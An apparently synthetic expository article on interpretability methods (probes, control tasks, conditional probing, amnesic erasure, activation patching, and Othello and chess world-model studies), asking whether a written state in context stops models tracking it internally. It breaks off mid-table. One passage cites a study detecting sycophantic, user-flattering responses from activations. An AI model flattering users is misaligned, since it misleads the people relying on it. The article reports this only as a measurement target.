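# Whether writing state into the context makes a model stop tracking that state internally

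## What it means for a model to track a state

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Many texts describe something that changes, such as a chess game, a recipe, or a record of the commands an engineer ran on a server. To continue such a text correctly, the model needs the *world state*, the facts that hold at that moment in the described world, such as which piece stands on which square or which files are locked. Some texts include these facts explicitly as a *written state*, which either a person or the model may have written. Other texts contain only a *history of updates*, the moves or commands from which a reader could work out the current state.

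The question is whether a model still computes a state from the history when that state is already written in its context. This matters most when the written state is wrong or out of date, because a model that only copies it has no separately computed state to check it against.

### A lamp and three presses

Suppose a model reads this story: *The lamp is on. Ana presses the switch. Ben presses the switch. Cara presses the switch. Dan walks in and sees that the lamp is* ... Each press reverses the lamp, so the right continuation is "off". That word appears nowhere in the story, so the model has to work it out by combining the lamp's opening state with the three presses. The story states the lamp's condition only once, as "on", and Ana's press made that false. A value like this, which was true when written but which a later event made false, is an *outdated value*.

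A second version of the story adds a sentence before Dan arrives: *That leaves the lamp off.* The right continuation is still "off", but a model can now produce it by copying. A model that followed every press and one that ignored them all will both answer "off", so we can't use the answer to distinguish them. Only the first model does *internal tracking*, which means computing the current state inside the network from the history, not just copying a written value.

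Models that must answer at once do badly on histories much longer than three presses. *WMIP* (2026) tested 18 models by giving them an initial state and a series of updates. When they could not write out steps, all 18 were less accurate than on single-step arithmetic, and accuracy fell as the sequences grew. A written state therefore gives a model information that it often fails to compute internally.

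### Inside the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, called its *embedding*. It then passes these vectors through a series of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each token as a running sum, which starts as the token's embedding and to which every layer adds its output. The paper calls this sum the *residual stream*. It may have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, and what one layer adds stays available to later layers unless some layer removes it. *Activations* are all the vectors that the network computes at each token and layer.

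Each layer has a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's vector separately, and an attention part, which moves information between tokens. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) points out that attention is the only operation in the network that makes one token's vector depend on another's. An attention head computes a value vector $v_j$ for each token $j$ and weights $A_{ij}$ that set how much of $v_j$ goes to token $i$. It forms the mixture $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ and adds a linear function of $r_i$ to the residual stream of token $i$. In the lamp story, attention at Cara's "switch" can bring in information from the opening "on" and from the two earlier presses, and the feed-forward parts can combine it, though only experiments can show whether a trained model does this.

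Researchers usually check this with a *probe*. They run the model on many lamp stories, record the residual stream at a chosen token and layer, and train a small classifier to predict from that vector whether the lamp is on or off. If the classifier succeeds on new stories, the vector contains the information in a readable form. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, note two cautions from earlier work. They write that a probe overstates what the network represents if the classifier learns to do the task itself, and that its score may mean little without a baseline. If the story contains the word "off", the probe may also be detecting only that word (the *copied-token confound*). A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers change the activations and observe the output, for instance by *activation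 patching*, which replaces activations in one run with those from another.

### Why a written state has no effect on earlier tokens

In language models of this kind, a mask in the attention step stops each token from taking information from later tokens. As Wu and colleagues state formally, the output at position $i$ therefore depends only on the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_i$ and the weights. The same holds for every activation at position $i$, so two texts with the same first $i$ tokens produce the same activations at those tokens, whatever comes next. *Lexico* (2024) gives this as the reason why software that runs these models can store the attention vectors of earlier tokens and reuse them as the text grows.

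The two lamp stories are identical up to the end of Cara's sentence. With fixed weights, a written state can change activations only at and after its own words, so if the model computed "off" at Cara's "switch" in the first story, it also did so in the second. Activations on the tokens before the written state are the same in both stories, so comparing probes there can't show any effect of writing the state. The change at later tokens may be large. At the token before the answer, the model can attend to the written "off" instead of the presses, and if the story continues with more presses, it can compute each new state starting from the written value.

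Any difference at earlier positions has to come from training, which changes the weights. During training the network predicts every next token in a text, and the errors at all positions adjust one shared set of weights. Wu and colleagues separate the contributions by imagining a copy of the weights $\theta_i$ for each position and writing $\ell_j$ for the expected error at position $j$:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

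The terms with $j > i$ measure how the computation at position $i$ affects errors at later positions. Because of these terms, the text that follows a token in the training data influences what the model learns to compute at that token. Wu and colleagues call it *pre-caching* when the model computes something useless for predicting the next token because it helps predict a later one. They call the alternative *breadcrumbs*, where features that help predict the next token happen to help predict later ones too.

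To measure the difference, they trained networks with the later-error terms removed. In one setting of an artificial task that required preparing values in advance, ordinary training reached an error of 0.003, while the restricted training reached 1.03, hardly better than the 1.26 from always outputting zero. With GPT-2, a small early language model, on ordinary English, the gap was slight, with a loss of 3.28 for ordinary training and 3.40 for restricted training. The gap grew with model size in a second family of models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. Models can therefore learn to pre-cache, but small models of ordinary text rarely do.

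*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes another way a model can come to learn a feature, called *circuit sharing*. The network applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that helps at one position also tends to appear at others where it has no use. The paper lists circuit sharing alongside pre-caching and the direct pressure to predict the next token.

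There are therefore two questions, and they need different experiments. The first is what a given model does when its prompt contains the state, which can be tested by giving the same model two prompts. The second is what a model learns when its training texts contain the state, which requires training two models on different texts. Answering one question does not settle the other, and it is not obvious in advance whether writing the state in the training texts strengthens or weakens internal tracking. Suppose the training stories give the lamp's condition after every press. The model must then predict each "on" or "off", so training rewards having the right value ready. But the model can get that value by reversing the one written after the previous press, so training on these words does not reward carrying the value across three presses. If the stories give the condition only at the end,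 training the model to predict it rewards following the whole history.

### Four things that "stops tracking" can mean

The phrase covers at least four different findings. The model may never compute the state. It may compute the state only when a question asks for it. It may compute the state and then not use it. Or it may compute the state less accurately than it otherwise would. Take a longer lamp story in which the text gives the lamp's condition, more presses follow, and a question comes at the end. If copying cannot explain the probe's success, the expected results are these:

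| What the model does | Probe at the later presses | Probe at the question | Editing the state in the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never computes the state | At chance | At chance | Nothing to edit |
| Computes it only when asked | At chance | Succeeds | Changes the answer if made at the question |
| Computes it but does not use it | Succeeds | May succeed | Leaves the answer as it was |
| Computes it less accurately | Succeeds less often than without the written state | Likewise | Changes the answer, less reliably |

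The hardest claim to establish is that a model never computes a state, because a failed probe shows only that one kind of classifier could not decode the state at the locations tested.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a model computing state on demand. Models read short texts about objects that people put into, remove from and move between seven boxes. In CodeLlama-13B, a model trained largely on program code, the researchers probed the last token before the answer. Probes for which box held each mentioned object had an accuracy below 0.3, where chance was about 0.12. Probes for whether an object was in the box named in the question had an accuracy near 0.9, where chance was about 0.5. The model had gathered what the question needed without keeping a full record of where the objects were. Tang and colleagues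 suspect that the texts encourage this because they name every object explicitly, which gives the model little reason to update a state step by step.

A computed state can also fail to reach the output. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked models to count identical items in a row, a task in which every item changes the total and no token records it. Past a certain length, exact counting collapsed. In six models with public weights, the reading from a probe on an early layer still rose with the true count beyond that length, though more weakly, while the reading at the last layer fell as the count rose. Whether the models appeared to use the count also depended on where the researchers intervened. Even at lengths the models could handle, changing the readable count at the final token almost never changed the answer. Shifting it across all the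 item positions in the middle layers changed the answer in three of the six models.

Loss of accuracy is the mildest of the four. Rofin and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello and probed it for the contents of each square. The probe recovered the contents less accurately for squares that had no bearing on which moves were legal next. The network still represented these squares, even though predicting the next move put no direct pressure on it to do so. Rofin and colleagues attribute this to pre-caching and circuit sharing.

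### Tokens as the only carrier between steps

One account of how models generate text seems to leave little room for internal tracking at all. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, are concerned with the *scratchpad*, also called chain of thought: the intermediate steps that a model writes as tokens before its answer. They ask the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval one can read the board, think, and add a single word. Whatever should survive into the next interval has to go on the board. They hold that a language model works under the same constraint. If $S_k$ is the token sequence at step $k$, $\mathcal{M}$ the model and $\oplus$ the operation of appending, then

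$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

and $S_k$ is the only thing that passes from one step to the next. A person's notes supplement memory; on this view a model's tokens replace it.

Levy and colleagues also conclude that a model need not use the tokens it writes in the way a reader would interpret them. For example, a program that computes each Catalan number (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42) from the earlier ones could add ten to each number before writing it down, then subtract ten whenever it reads one back. The program would work just as well, but anyone who took the written numbers at face value would be misled. Similarly, if a model writes "off", this does not by itself show that its next step treats the word as the lamp's condition.

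Besides the tokens, real systems store keys and values, the vectors that attention reads from earlier tokens, in the KV cache. Levy and colleagues argue that this cache only saves work, since the model could recompute all of it from the tokens. Two papers support them. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) states as a lemma that, for fixed weights, the cached vectors are a deterministic function of the tokens so far. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026), Qasim, Zhang and colleagues tested this on six models. They generated 30 tokens with the cache and again without it, always taking the most likely token, and got identical text each time.

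Although the cache holds "no additional information" beyond the tokens, it can hold results that are only implicit in the text. In the first lamp story, a reader has to infer from the tokens that the lamp is off. If the model worked this out at Cara's "switch", the activations there hold the result, and later tokens can read it through attention. Discarding the cache and rebuilding it would restore the same result at the same place. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* accordingly describes the same architecture as a recurrent network that carries a hidden state of unlimited size from step to step. The two descriptions agree mathematically, but neither establishes whether a model tracks a state.

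Dai and Fan offer direct evidence that activations can carry such results. They replaced the activations of the last eight to twelve items in a counting sequence with those from a sequence of a different length, without changing the text. In one model, gpt-oss-20b, the count then continued exactly from the transplanted total in 10 of 13 test cases; in two others it did so in 9 of 20 and 7 of 18. When they made the same edit to a history of objects changing places, the model's answers moved toward the transplanted state in 28 to 59 percent of questions, compared with 13 to 39 percent for a sham edit. This effect is modest and comes from a single model.

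A result held in activations is still less accessible than a written one. The essay *information flow in transformers* explains that only some later operations can use a value computed inside a transformer. Attention at each layer reads what earlier tokens held at that same layer, so layer 10 of a later token cannot read a value that first appears at layer 20. A written "off" enters at the first layer, so every layer of every later token can use it. Writing also lets a model work out the state again from the text. When Dai and Fan let the model reason in writing before it answered the questions about moved objects, it went back over the history and undid the transplant in 38 of 39 cases.

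## How to tell a computed state from a copied word

A probe that detects only an "on" or "off" copied from an earlier sentence will still score well if most of the written values are true. How much copying can inflate the probe's score therefore depends on how many of the written values in the test stories are outdated.

### A probe that only copies

Suppose a test set has 1,000 stories about a lamp, and each states the lamp's condition once, as "on" in half of the stories and "off" in the other half. In 500 stories, nobody presses the switch after that. In another 200, someone presses it an even number of times, so the lamp ends up in the condition the text stated. In the remaining 300, the number of presses is odd, so the stated condition is outdated. A probe that reads only the written value is right about the first 700 stories and wrong about the other 300. Its score of 70 percent could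 easily be mistaken for that of a model that tracks the lamp but makes some mistakes.

| What the probe reads | No presses after the written value (500 stories) | Even number of presses (200) | Odd number of presses (300) | All stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The written value | 100% | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| The written value, reversed if any press followed | 100% | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| The computed state | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

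Sorting the test cases by whether the written value is outdated exposes the copying. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) sorts its cases this way for an agent that has to know which files are locked. The stories with an even number of presses matter too. A network that reverses the written value after any press, without counting, gets every outdated value right and scores 80 percent overall. It differs from a network that follows each press only on the 200 stories in which the lamp changed and changed back.

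A low score on outdated values is harder to interpret. Copying the written word gives the right answer in 70 percent of these stories, so a probe trained on them may learn to rely on that word even if the activations also hold a fainter form of the computed state. In that case, the probe fails because its training set was unbalanced. If half of the training stories have an outdated value, copying is right only 50 percent of the time, which is chance, and training favors any better signal in the activations.

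### What a probe could score on its own

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, an early language model, and probes that label each word with its part of speech. They built a *control task* by assigning each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random, which the word keeps wherever it occurs. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorizing which word has which label. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

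A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3 percent accuracy on parts of speech and 92.8 percent on the random labels, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. A linear probe reached 97.2 percent on parts of speech but 71.2 percent on the random labels, a selectivity of 26 points. The linear probe's accuracy on parts of speech is therefore better evidence about the network.

High selectivity doesn't rule out copying, however. A linear probe that reads a copied "on" would predict the lamps' states well but would be poor at memorizing random labels for a large vocabulary, so it would look highly selective. Belinkov (2021) adds in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build them for properties of whole sentences. The control score also depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting*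 (2022) found that it fell substantially when random weights replaced the trained network's. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still presents control tasks as the check on a high probe score.

*Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), which tests whether language models represent the geometry of technical drawings, combines three controls that address the problem more directly: probes trained on shuffled labels, probes on a network with random weights, and a classifier that receives only the raw input. Shuffled labels show how well a probe can fit noise. Random weights show how much information the architecture passes along without learning, which Belinkov reports can be significant. But an untrained network has not learned to look up the most recent statement about a lamp, so it will usually copy less than a trained one, and comparing the two leaves much of the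 copying undetected.

The classifier that receives only the input is a *text-only baseline*. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both this baseline and always guessing the most common answer. Its text classifier uses TF-IDF, which counts words and pairs of neighboring words and gives rarer ones more weight. Baselines like this can be hard to beat. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared text classifiers with probes on activations at recognizing responses that flatter the user. It measured AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random flattering response above a random other one. For Gemma-3-12B, the words alone gave 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on opinions, and the activations added only 0.01 to 0.03. For Llama-3.1-8B,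 the words gave 0.88 and 0.84, and the activations added 0.03 to 0.08.

The most useful text-only baseline for state tracking is one that can copy a written value but can't compute a new one, such as a rule that always outputs the last written value. A TF-IDF baseline is too weak because word counts don't record which of two written values came last. Attention can find the latest one, so a probe may beat TF-IDF on lamp stories purely by copying. A classifier that simulates every press is too strong, because it scores 100 percent from the text and no probe could beat it.

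The baseline also needs the same text as the model. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained probes and a text baseline to predict whether a model would decide to intervene. The probes beat the baseline only modestly before the model reasoned in writing, but by a wide margin afterwards. The paper infers that reasoning adds information about the decision that the prompt did not supply. That may be right, but the added information could simply be in the words of the reasoning. If the model has written down its decision, a probe can copy it, but a baseline trained only on the prompt has no access to it. Training the baseline on the prompt and the reasoning together would show whether this explains the gap.

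A *mention probe* tests only whether the text has mentioned an object, not what state the object is in. Tang and colleagues used such probes for their boxes. If a mention probe succeeds where a probe for the object's location fails, the activations hold the word but not where the object is. If both succeed, the activations may still hold only the object's starting location, copied along with its name.

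### What remains once the written value is known

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, offer a measure of what the activations contain beyond a baseline:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B, R)$$

Here $Y$ is the fact to predict, the lamp's current condition. $R$ is the vector of activations at the chosen token and layer, and $B$ is the baseline, in this case the last written value. $\mathcal V$ is the family of classifiers that the researcher allows, for instance all linear probes. The term $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains when the best classifier in the family receives $B$:

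$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[B](Y)\right]$$

In this formula, $f[B](Y)$ is the probability that classifier $f$ gives to the true condition after receiving $B$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over stories, and $\inf$ gives the lowest average any classifier in the family can reach. $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B, R)$ is the same quantity for classifiers that receive both the written value and the activations. With base-2 logarithms, both quantities are in bits.

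In the lamp stories the written value is right 70 percent of the time. The best a classifier can do with it alone is to give the written condition a probability of 0.7, which leaves

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B) = -0.7\log_2 0.7 - 0.3\log_2 0.3 \approx 0.88 \text{ bits.}$$

The second term can't fall below zero, so the activations can explain at most 0.88 bits. They explain all 0.88 bits if they hold the computed state in a form that the probe can read, and none if they hold only the copied word. Activations that hold the written value, reversed once if there were any presses, explain about 0.40 bits, because a probe that also receives the written value can tell when the activations differ from it and adjust its confidence. A positive result therefore shows that the activations hold more than the copied word, but not that the model follows every update.

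The researcher trains one probe on the written value joined to the activations and another on the written value joined to a vector of zeros, then subtracts the second score from the first. Comparing a probe on the activations alone with a probe on the written value alone can miss information that the activations add. Suppose the activations hold the current condition of changed lamps and nothing about unchanged ones. A probe that receives only these activations is right about the 30 percent of lamps that changed and guesses correctly on half of the rest, so it scores 65 percent. Copying the written value scores 70 percent, which makes the activations appear to add nothing. But a probe that receives both the activations and the written value scores 100 percent.

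Hewitt and colleagues found a difference of this kind in real networks. In ELMo, plain subtraction gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in the first layer above the word embeddings and 0.16 in the next. Conditioning on the embeddings gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss between the layers was information that the word's embedding already supplied. In RoBERTa, a transformer, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers under plain subtraction, but the part that the embeddings could not supply persisted into much deeper layers.

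The choice of $\mathcal V$ can determine the result. Suppose the activations record only whether the number of presses since the written value was odd or even. That record and the written value together determine whether the lamp is on. A linear probe still gains nothing, because an odd number means the lamp is off if the written value is "on" and on if the written value is "off", and a weighted sum can't express that dependence. A probe with one hidden layer gains the full 0.88 bits. The model in this example has tracked all the presses without combining them with the starting value, but a researcher who used only linear probes would conclude that it tracks nothing.

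Suppose the text states the lamp's condition correctly after every press. Then $B$ always equals $Y$ and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B)$ is zero, so the measure is zero whether the model only copies each value or also works out the lamp's condition from the presses. More stories or a better probe cannot help, because the copied word and the computed state agree in every example. To separate them, the researcher has to intervene, either by changing the text so that they disagree or by changing the activations directly.

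### Changing what the text states

Probing before the value is written rules out copying, because activations can't contain a copy of a later word. If a probe finds "off" at Cara's "switch" before the word has appeared in the story, the model must have derived it.

This reasoning weakens close to the written word, since a model that is about to write "off" has to represent that word to produce it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, measured how strong the effect can be. Their models solved puzzles in writing, comparing several named candidates before settling on one. They trained two probes of the same design on the same activations, taken at the token just before a model first named a wrong candidate and before it had named the right one. One probe predicted the candidate the model would name next, and the other predicted its final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B,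 the probe for the next name was right 96.6 percent of the time, compared with 23.4 percent for guessing among the wrong candidates. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1 percent of the time, close to its chance level of 18.6 percent. As the model approached the final answer in its conclusion, accuracy for that answer rose from 18 percent sixteen tokens before it to 39 percent four tokens before it and 86 percent at the token just before it.

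Han and colleagues also report the opposite result. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about multiple-choice exam questions, a different kind of probe read the final answer much better than the next candidate. The model, task, positions and probe all changed together, so the researchers can't tell which change reversed the result. For the lamp stories, the lesson is to probe some distance before the value, at a token whose next word has nothing to do with the lamp. If a probe succeeds only at the last token before "off", the model may not work out the answer until that token.

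A probe that fails at the earlier tokens may be unable to detect the answer even if it is there. Han and colleagues tested this by adding an artificial signal for the final answer to the activations, and their probe detected it at a tenth of full strength. The probe's failure is therefore stronger evidence that no similar signal was present, but the model might encode the answer in another way that the probe would miss.

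Another design deletes the written state at test time and keeps the history of updates. If the answers stay correct, the model can work out the state from the history. Mouseli and Moayedi do something similar when they remove an agent's earlier notes from its prompt and leave the record of events in place. But correct answers don't show that the model works out the state when the written value is there to copy, since it may follow the updates only when it has to. Wrong answers are also ambiguous, because a model trained on texts that always include the state may do badly when the text is unfamiliar or its length changes. Replacing the written state with a neutral sentence of the same length removes the difference in length, but the text may still be unfamiliar.

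The researcher can also make the written state false instead of deleting it. For example, the presses leave the lamp off, but the text says "on". The model should then answer "on" if it copies the word and "off" if it uses the state it computed. False statements also make probes informative again. If a random half of the statements are false, the written value carries no information about the lamp's true state, so the uncertainty that the activations could remove rises from zero to one bit. Later sections describe experiments that gave models false running states in permutation problems.

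An answer that follows the false statement doesn't show whether the model tracked the state. The model may have computed "off" and then answered from the text anyway, so the activations need testing separately. Whether the answer is a mistake is also debatable, since a reader who sees three presses followed by "That leaves the lamp on" could reasonably suppose that the story left out a press. Outdated values avoid this ambiguity because the statement was true when it was written and the later presses plainly override it. However, they occur only where the text stops reporting the new state, so they can't show what a model does when every update comes with a correct statement.

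### Why a decodable state need not be a used one

These probes all show what the activations contain, but not what the model does with that information. Belinkov explains that this is because a probe is a separate classifier, trained after the model on a different task, and its training doesn't involve the model's output. A layer can write a fact into the residual stream without any later operation using it.

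In their box stories, Tang and colleagues used probes to detect that the jar had been removed after a phrase such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". The probes worked on the activations at both "jar" and the box number, but they worked better at the box number. The researchers then erased this information at one token at a time. Erasing it at "jar" in the early layers made the model list the jar among the box's contents again. Erasing it at the box number did not, so the model was not using the information there for this purpose, even though the probes worked better there.

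The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, changing the activations on the objects altered the predicted number, although probes could read the count there only weakly. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the same positions, but changing the activations there had no effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separated a language model's activations into many small features. Removing features that mattered both to a probe and to the model's true-or-false answers flipped those answers far more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

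### Erasing a state

To test use directly, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove a property from the activations and measure how much the model's predictions suffer. For a linear probe with a single weight vector $w$, the part of an activation vector $h$ that affects the prediction lies along $w$. Subtracting it gives

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

and now $w \cdot h' = 0$, so this probe can no longer tell the cases apart. Another linear probe may still succeed along a different direction. The method therefore trains a new probe on the altered vectors, removes its direction as well, and repeats until no linear probe does more than about one point better than always guessing the most common answer.

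Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT, a language model that predicts words from the surrounding sentence. Probes identified broad parts of speech with 92 percent accuracy, and erasing this information reduced BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94 percent to 62 percent. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 90 percent, so most of the loss came from erasing parts of speech in particular. Probes also identified where phrases begin with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for always guessing the most common answer. Erasing this information from the last layer left word prediction at 94 percent. BERT may have used it in earlier layers, but the final step did not depend on it.

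The comparison with random directions matters most when many directions are erased. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 directions to erase grammatical relations between words, and BERT's accuracy fell to 7 percent. Removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12 percent, so most of the loss would have occurred whichever directions they removed.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) judges such an edit by whether it removes the property completely and leaves other properties unchanged. The second criterion is hard to meet when the edit relies on a probe. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that even under favorable conditions, a probe gives some weight to features other than its target, so an erasure based on that probe also damages those features.

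Erasure also can't show where a value came from. At the token before the answer, a copied "off" and a computed "off" may lie along the same directions, so erasing one would erase the other. The researcher can avoid this by erasing at Cara's "switch", before "off" has appeared in the text. But if the next sentence says "That leaves the lamp off", the model can still answer from that sentence, so the erasure may have no visible effect even if the model tracked every press.

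### Patching when two routes lead to the answer

Activation patching changes one fact while keeping the rest of the activations realistic. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) advise using two similar prompts that differ in a key fact (*How to use and interpret activation patching*). Activations from one prompt are replaced with those from the other, and the change in the output shows how much they matter to the difference between the prompts. The experiment can't detect anything the prompts share, so the choice of prompts determines what it can find.

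For the lamp, both stories should open with "The lamp is on". In one, Ana, Ben and Cara press the switch, and the lamp ends up off. In the other, Ben *passes* the switch, so it is pressed only twice and the lamp ends up on. Neither story contains "off" before the end of Cara's sentence, and both contain "on", so a difference between the activations at Cara's "switch" can't be a copied lamp word. The researcher inserts the activations from the two-press story into the three-press story at that token and checks whether the answer moves from "off" toward "on". Inserting activations from a one-press story, which also leaves the lamp off, should not change the answer. If it does, the activations probably carry a count of presses or some other partial result.

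Suppose the three-press story continues with "That leaves the lamp off". If patching Cara's "switch" still shifts the answer toward "on", the computed state reaches the output despite the written one. If the answer stays the same, the model may have computed nothing, or it may have two routes to "off", either of which is enough. Heimersheim and Nanda compare having two such routes to an OR gate, whose output is positive if at least one input is positive. Breaking one input has no effect while the other still works, so they recommend starting from a run in which both are broken and restoring one at a time. Restoring a component can show that it is sufficient for the behavior, and breaking it can show that it is necessary, but neither result implies the other.

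In the lamp story, this means also disabling the written word, for example by replacing its activations with those from a neutral sentence such as "That leaves the lamp there". If patching Cara's "switch" now changes the answer, the model had computed the lamp's state even though the text was about to supply it. The experiment still doesn't show that the model uses this state when the written word is intact. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" attention heads that normally contribute little but take over when others fail. In one study, they compensated for about 70 percent of the lost effect. A computed state could be a similar backup for the written word.

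Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different ways of altering the prompt and measuring the output could lead to different conclusions about which parts of a model matter. Patching only one direction within a vector can also mislead, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates with a very small network. Suppose the network receives a number $x$ and has three hidden units, $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = x$, with output $2h_2 + h_3$. The output ignores $h_1$, and $h_2$ never varies, so only $h_3$ carries $x$ to the output. If a researcher takes a second input $x'$ and patches along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, the patch adds $(x' - x)/2$ to each of those two units. The output becomes $x'$, exactly as if the researcher had patched $h_3$. The patch works by activating a normally dormant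 connection from $h_2$ to the output, so its success doesn't show that the network stores $x$ in the patched direction for later use.

The same thing could happen with a direction that a probe picks out for "off". A simple check is to patch the whole vector at the same place, which does not activate a dormant connection. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case from the earlier paper in which patching one direction in a feed-forward part reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7 percent, while patching that part's entire output increased it by 8 percent. Researchers disagree about how far such a result discredits the direction, and *Whose Effect Is It?* also notes a published reply arguing that such effects can still be meaningful.

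## Chess and Othello models given moves, piece names or full boards

Board games suit these tests well because the sequence of moves determines the position, a short program can compute that position for comparison, and the researcher can choose how much of it the training text states. The text may contain only moves, moves with piece names, or a full description of the board.

### Reading Othello positions from moves

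In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own color, and the trapped discs then change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in lists of moves. Each move is one token that names a square, such as "A4", and the text doesn't mention colors, rules or a board.

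After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To check whether it had memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opens with C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. That copy's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02 percent of the time.

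They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Telling occupied squares from empty ones requires no tracking. Apart from the four center squares, which hold discs from the start, a square is occupied exactly when its name has occurred in the list, so a probe can detect occupied squares from copied tokens. Color does require tracking, because a disc can change color many times after the one move that names its square, and no token records the change.

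A probe that always answers "empty" gets about 47 percent of squares wrong. The linear probes got at least 20 percent wrong, not much better than the 27 to 29 percent for a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7 percent wrong at the trained network's best layer, compared with at least 25 percent on random weights. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

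*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the linear probes had failed because of the labels. With each disc labeled "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, linear probes reached 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with about 75 percent for black and white. "Mine" means black on odd moves and white on even ones, so the probes for black and white failed for the same reason as the linear probes in the lamp example, where the number of presses was odd or even.

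Both teams also tested whether the network uses the board that the probes read. They changed the activations so that a probe's output showed one altered square, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Without the change, the predictions averaged 2.7 errors, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's output changed, which reduced the average to 0.12. Nanda and colleagues just added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" at each layer and got 0.10. The predicted moves therefore depend, at least in part, on the decoded board.

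The network's predicted moves may also depend on something besides its internal board. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the probes read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest at which the predicted moves were all legal. From about the thirtieth move on, the predicted moves were sometimes all legal at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the full board, and this became more common toward the end of the game. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. But editing the internal board still worked in these late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network seems to combine the board with shortcuts that don't need all of it.

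The basic finding has held up in other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Mistral and LLaMA-2, on Othello moves and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board.

### Chess moves that already name the piece

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) applied the method to chess, using 16 million games by human players. Chess has more to track, since each square can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in either color. Linear probes on a 16-layer network identified the contents of 99.6 percent of squares, and probes on an 8-layer network identified 99.1 percent. Probes on the same networks with random weights identified about 75 percent.

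To test whether the network uses its internal board state to choose moves, Karvonen found the piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece from the activations, leaving the list of moves unchanged. He then checked whether the network's new moves were legal on a board without that piece. In the 16-layer network, the share of legal moves rose from 41 percent without the edit to 92 percent with it. The edit also made the positions of other pawns less distinct in the probe's output.

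The text given to Karvonen's network contains some written state, although the network is usually described as seeing only moves. The games were in PGN, the standard format for chess records, where "Nf3" means that a knight moves to the square f3. The "N" shows what now stands on f3, and this stays true until the knight leaves or the opponent captures it. A probe could therefore get many squares right by finding the latest move to a square and copying the letter. It would go wrong on squares that a piece has since left, because PGN normally omits the starting square. A reader has to know where the knights were to work out from "Nf3" that g1 is now empty.

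Other notations leave out different facts. In UCI, a notation for chess software, a move consists of its starting square and its ending square:

| Notation | A knight's move from g1 to f3 | What the text leaves out |
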